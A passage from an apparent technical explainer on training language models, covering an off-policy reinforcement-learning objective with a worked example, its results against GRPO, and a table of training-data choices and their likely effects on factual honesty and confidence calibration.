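β × ln(new probability / old probability) = reward − V,

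V = β × ln(average of exp(reward/β)),

where the average covers all the attempts at a question and β controls how far the model may move. Suppose β is 1 and two of eight attempts are right. V is then 0.36, so each right attempt should become 1.9 times as likely and each wrong one 0.7 times as likely. Training reduces the squared distance from these targets. They depend only on the old copy's probabilities and the rewards, so they remain valid as the model changes.

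OAPL beat a version of GRPO that corrects for outdated attempts on three sets of competition maths problems. It also matched DeepCoder, a coding model trained with GRPO, using about a third as many generated answers, even when those answers came from a copy of the model up to 400 updates old. Strictly on-policy data therefore isn't necessary for learning to reason. These experiments didn't test teacher data, since the model still learned from its own earlier text, and Ritter and colleagues measured reasoning rather than honesty. Calibration training may depend more on on-policy data. When Ma and colleagues moved theirs off-policy, both accuracy and calibration got worse.

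### Choosing data by aim

Style is the easiest thing for a student model to learn from a teacher, and Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. A model's own answers are the natural data for training it to report confidence, because the confidence has to match that model's success rate. Informed self-distillation can undermine this match, because the student learns the certainty of a teacher that has seen the solution. Some calibration rewards also lower accuracy by a few points.

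| Aim | Suitable data | Likely effect on honesty | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | Documents or teacher answers, with SFT or forward KL, plus anchoring or the model's own answers to protect what it knows | More errors on old facts, and possibly fewer admissions of ignorance | Strong that unfamiliar facts can do harm; weak on whether on-policy text reduces it |
| New reasoning skill | Teacher solutions until the student sometimes succeeds, then its own attempts with a well-matched teacher or a correctness check | Depends on whether the teacher or reward favours "I don't know" over a guess | Good for the skill in maths and artificial tasks; weak for distillation's effect on honesty |
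| Style or format | Own answers for factual requests, outside examples for the rest | Small if the examples contain no unfamiliar facts; a teacher's confident tone may carry over | Moderate, mostly from older models writing biographies |
| Confidence reporting | Own answers, both right and wrong, with labels or rewards for accurate confidence | Better calibration, and often better discrimination | Fairly strong for small models on maths and short factual questions; little on long answers |
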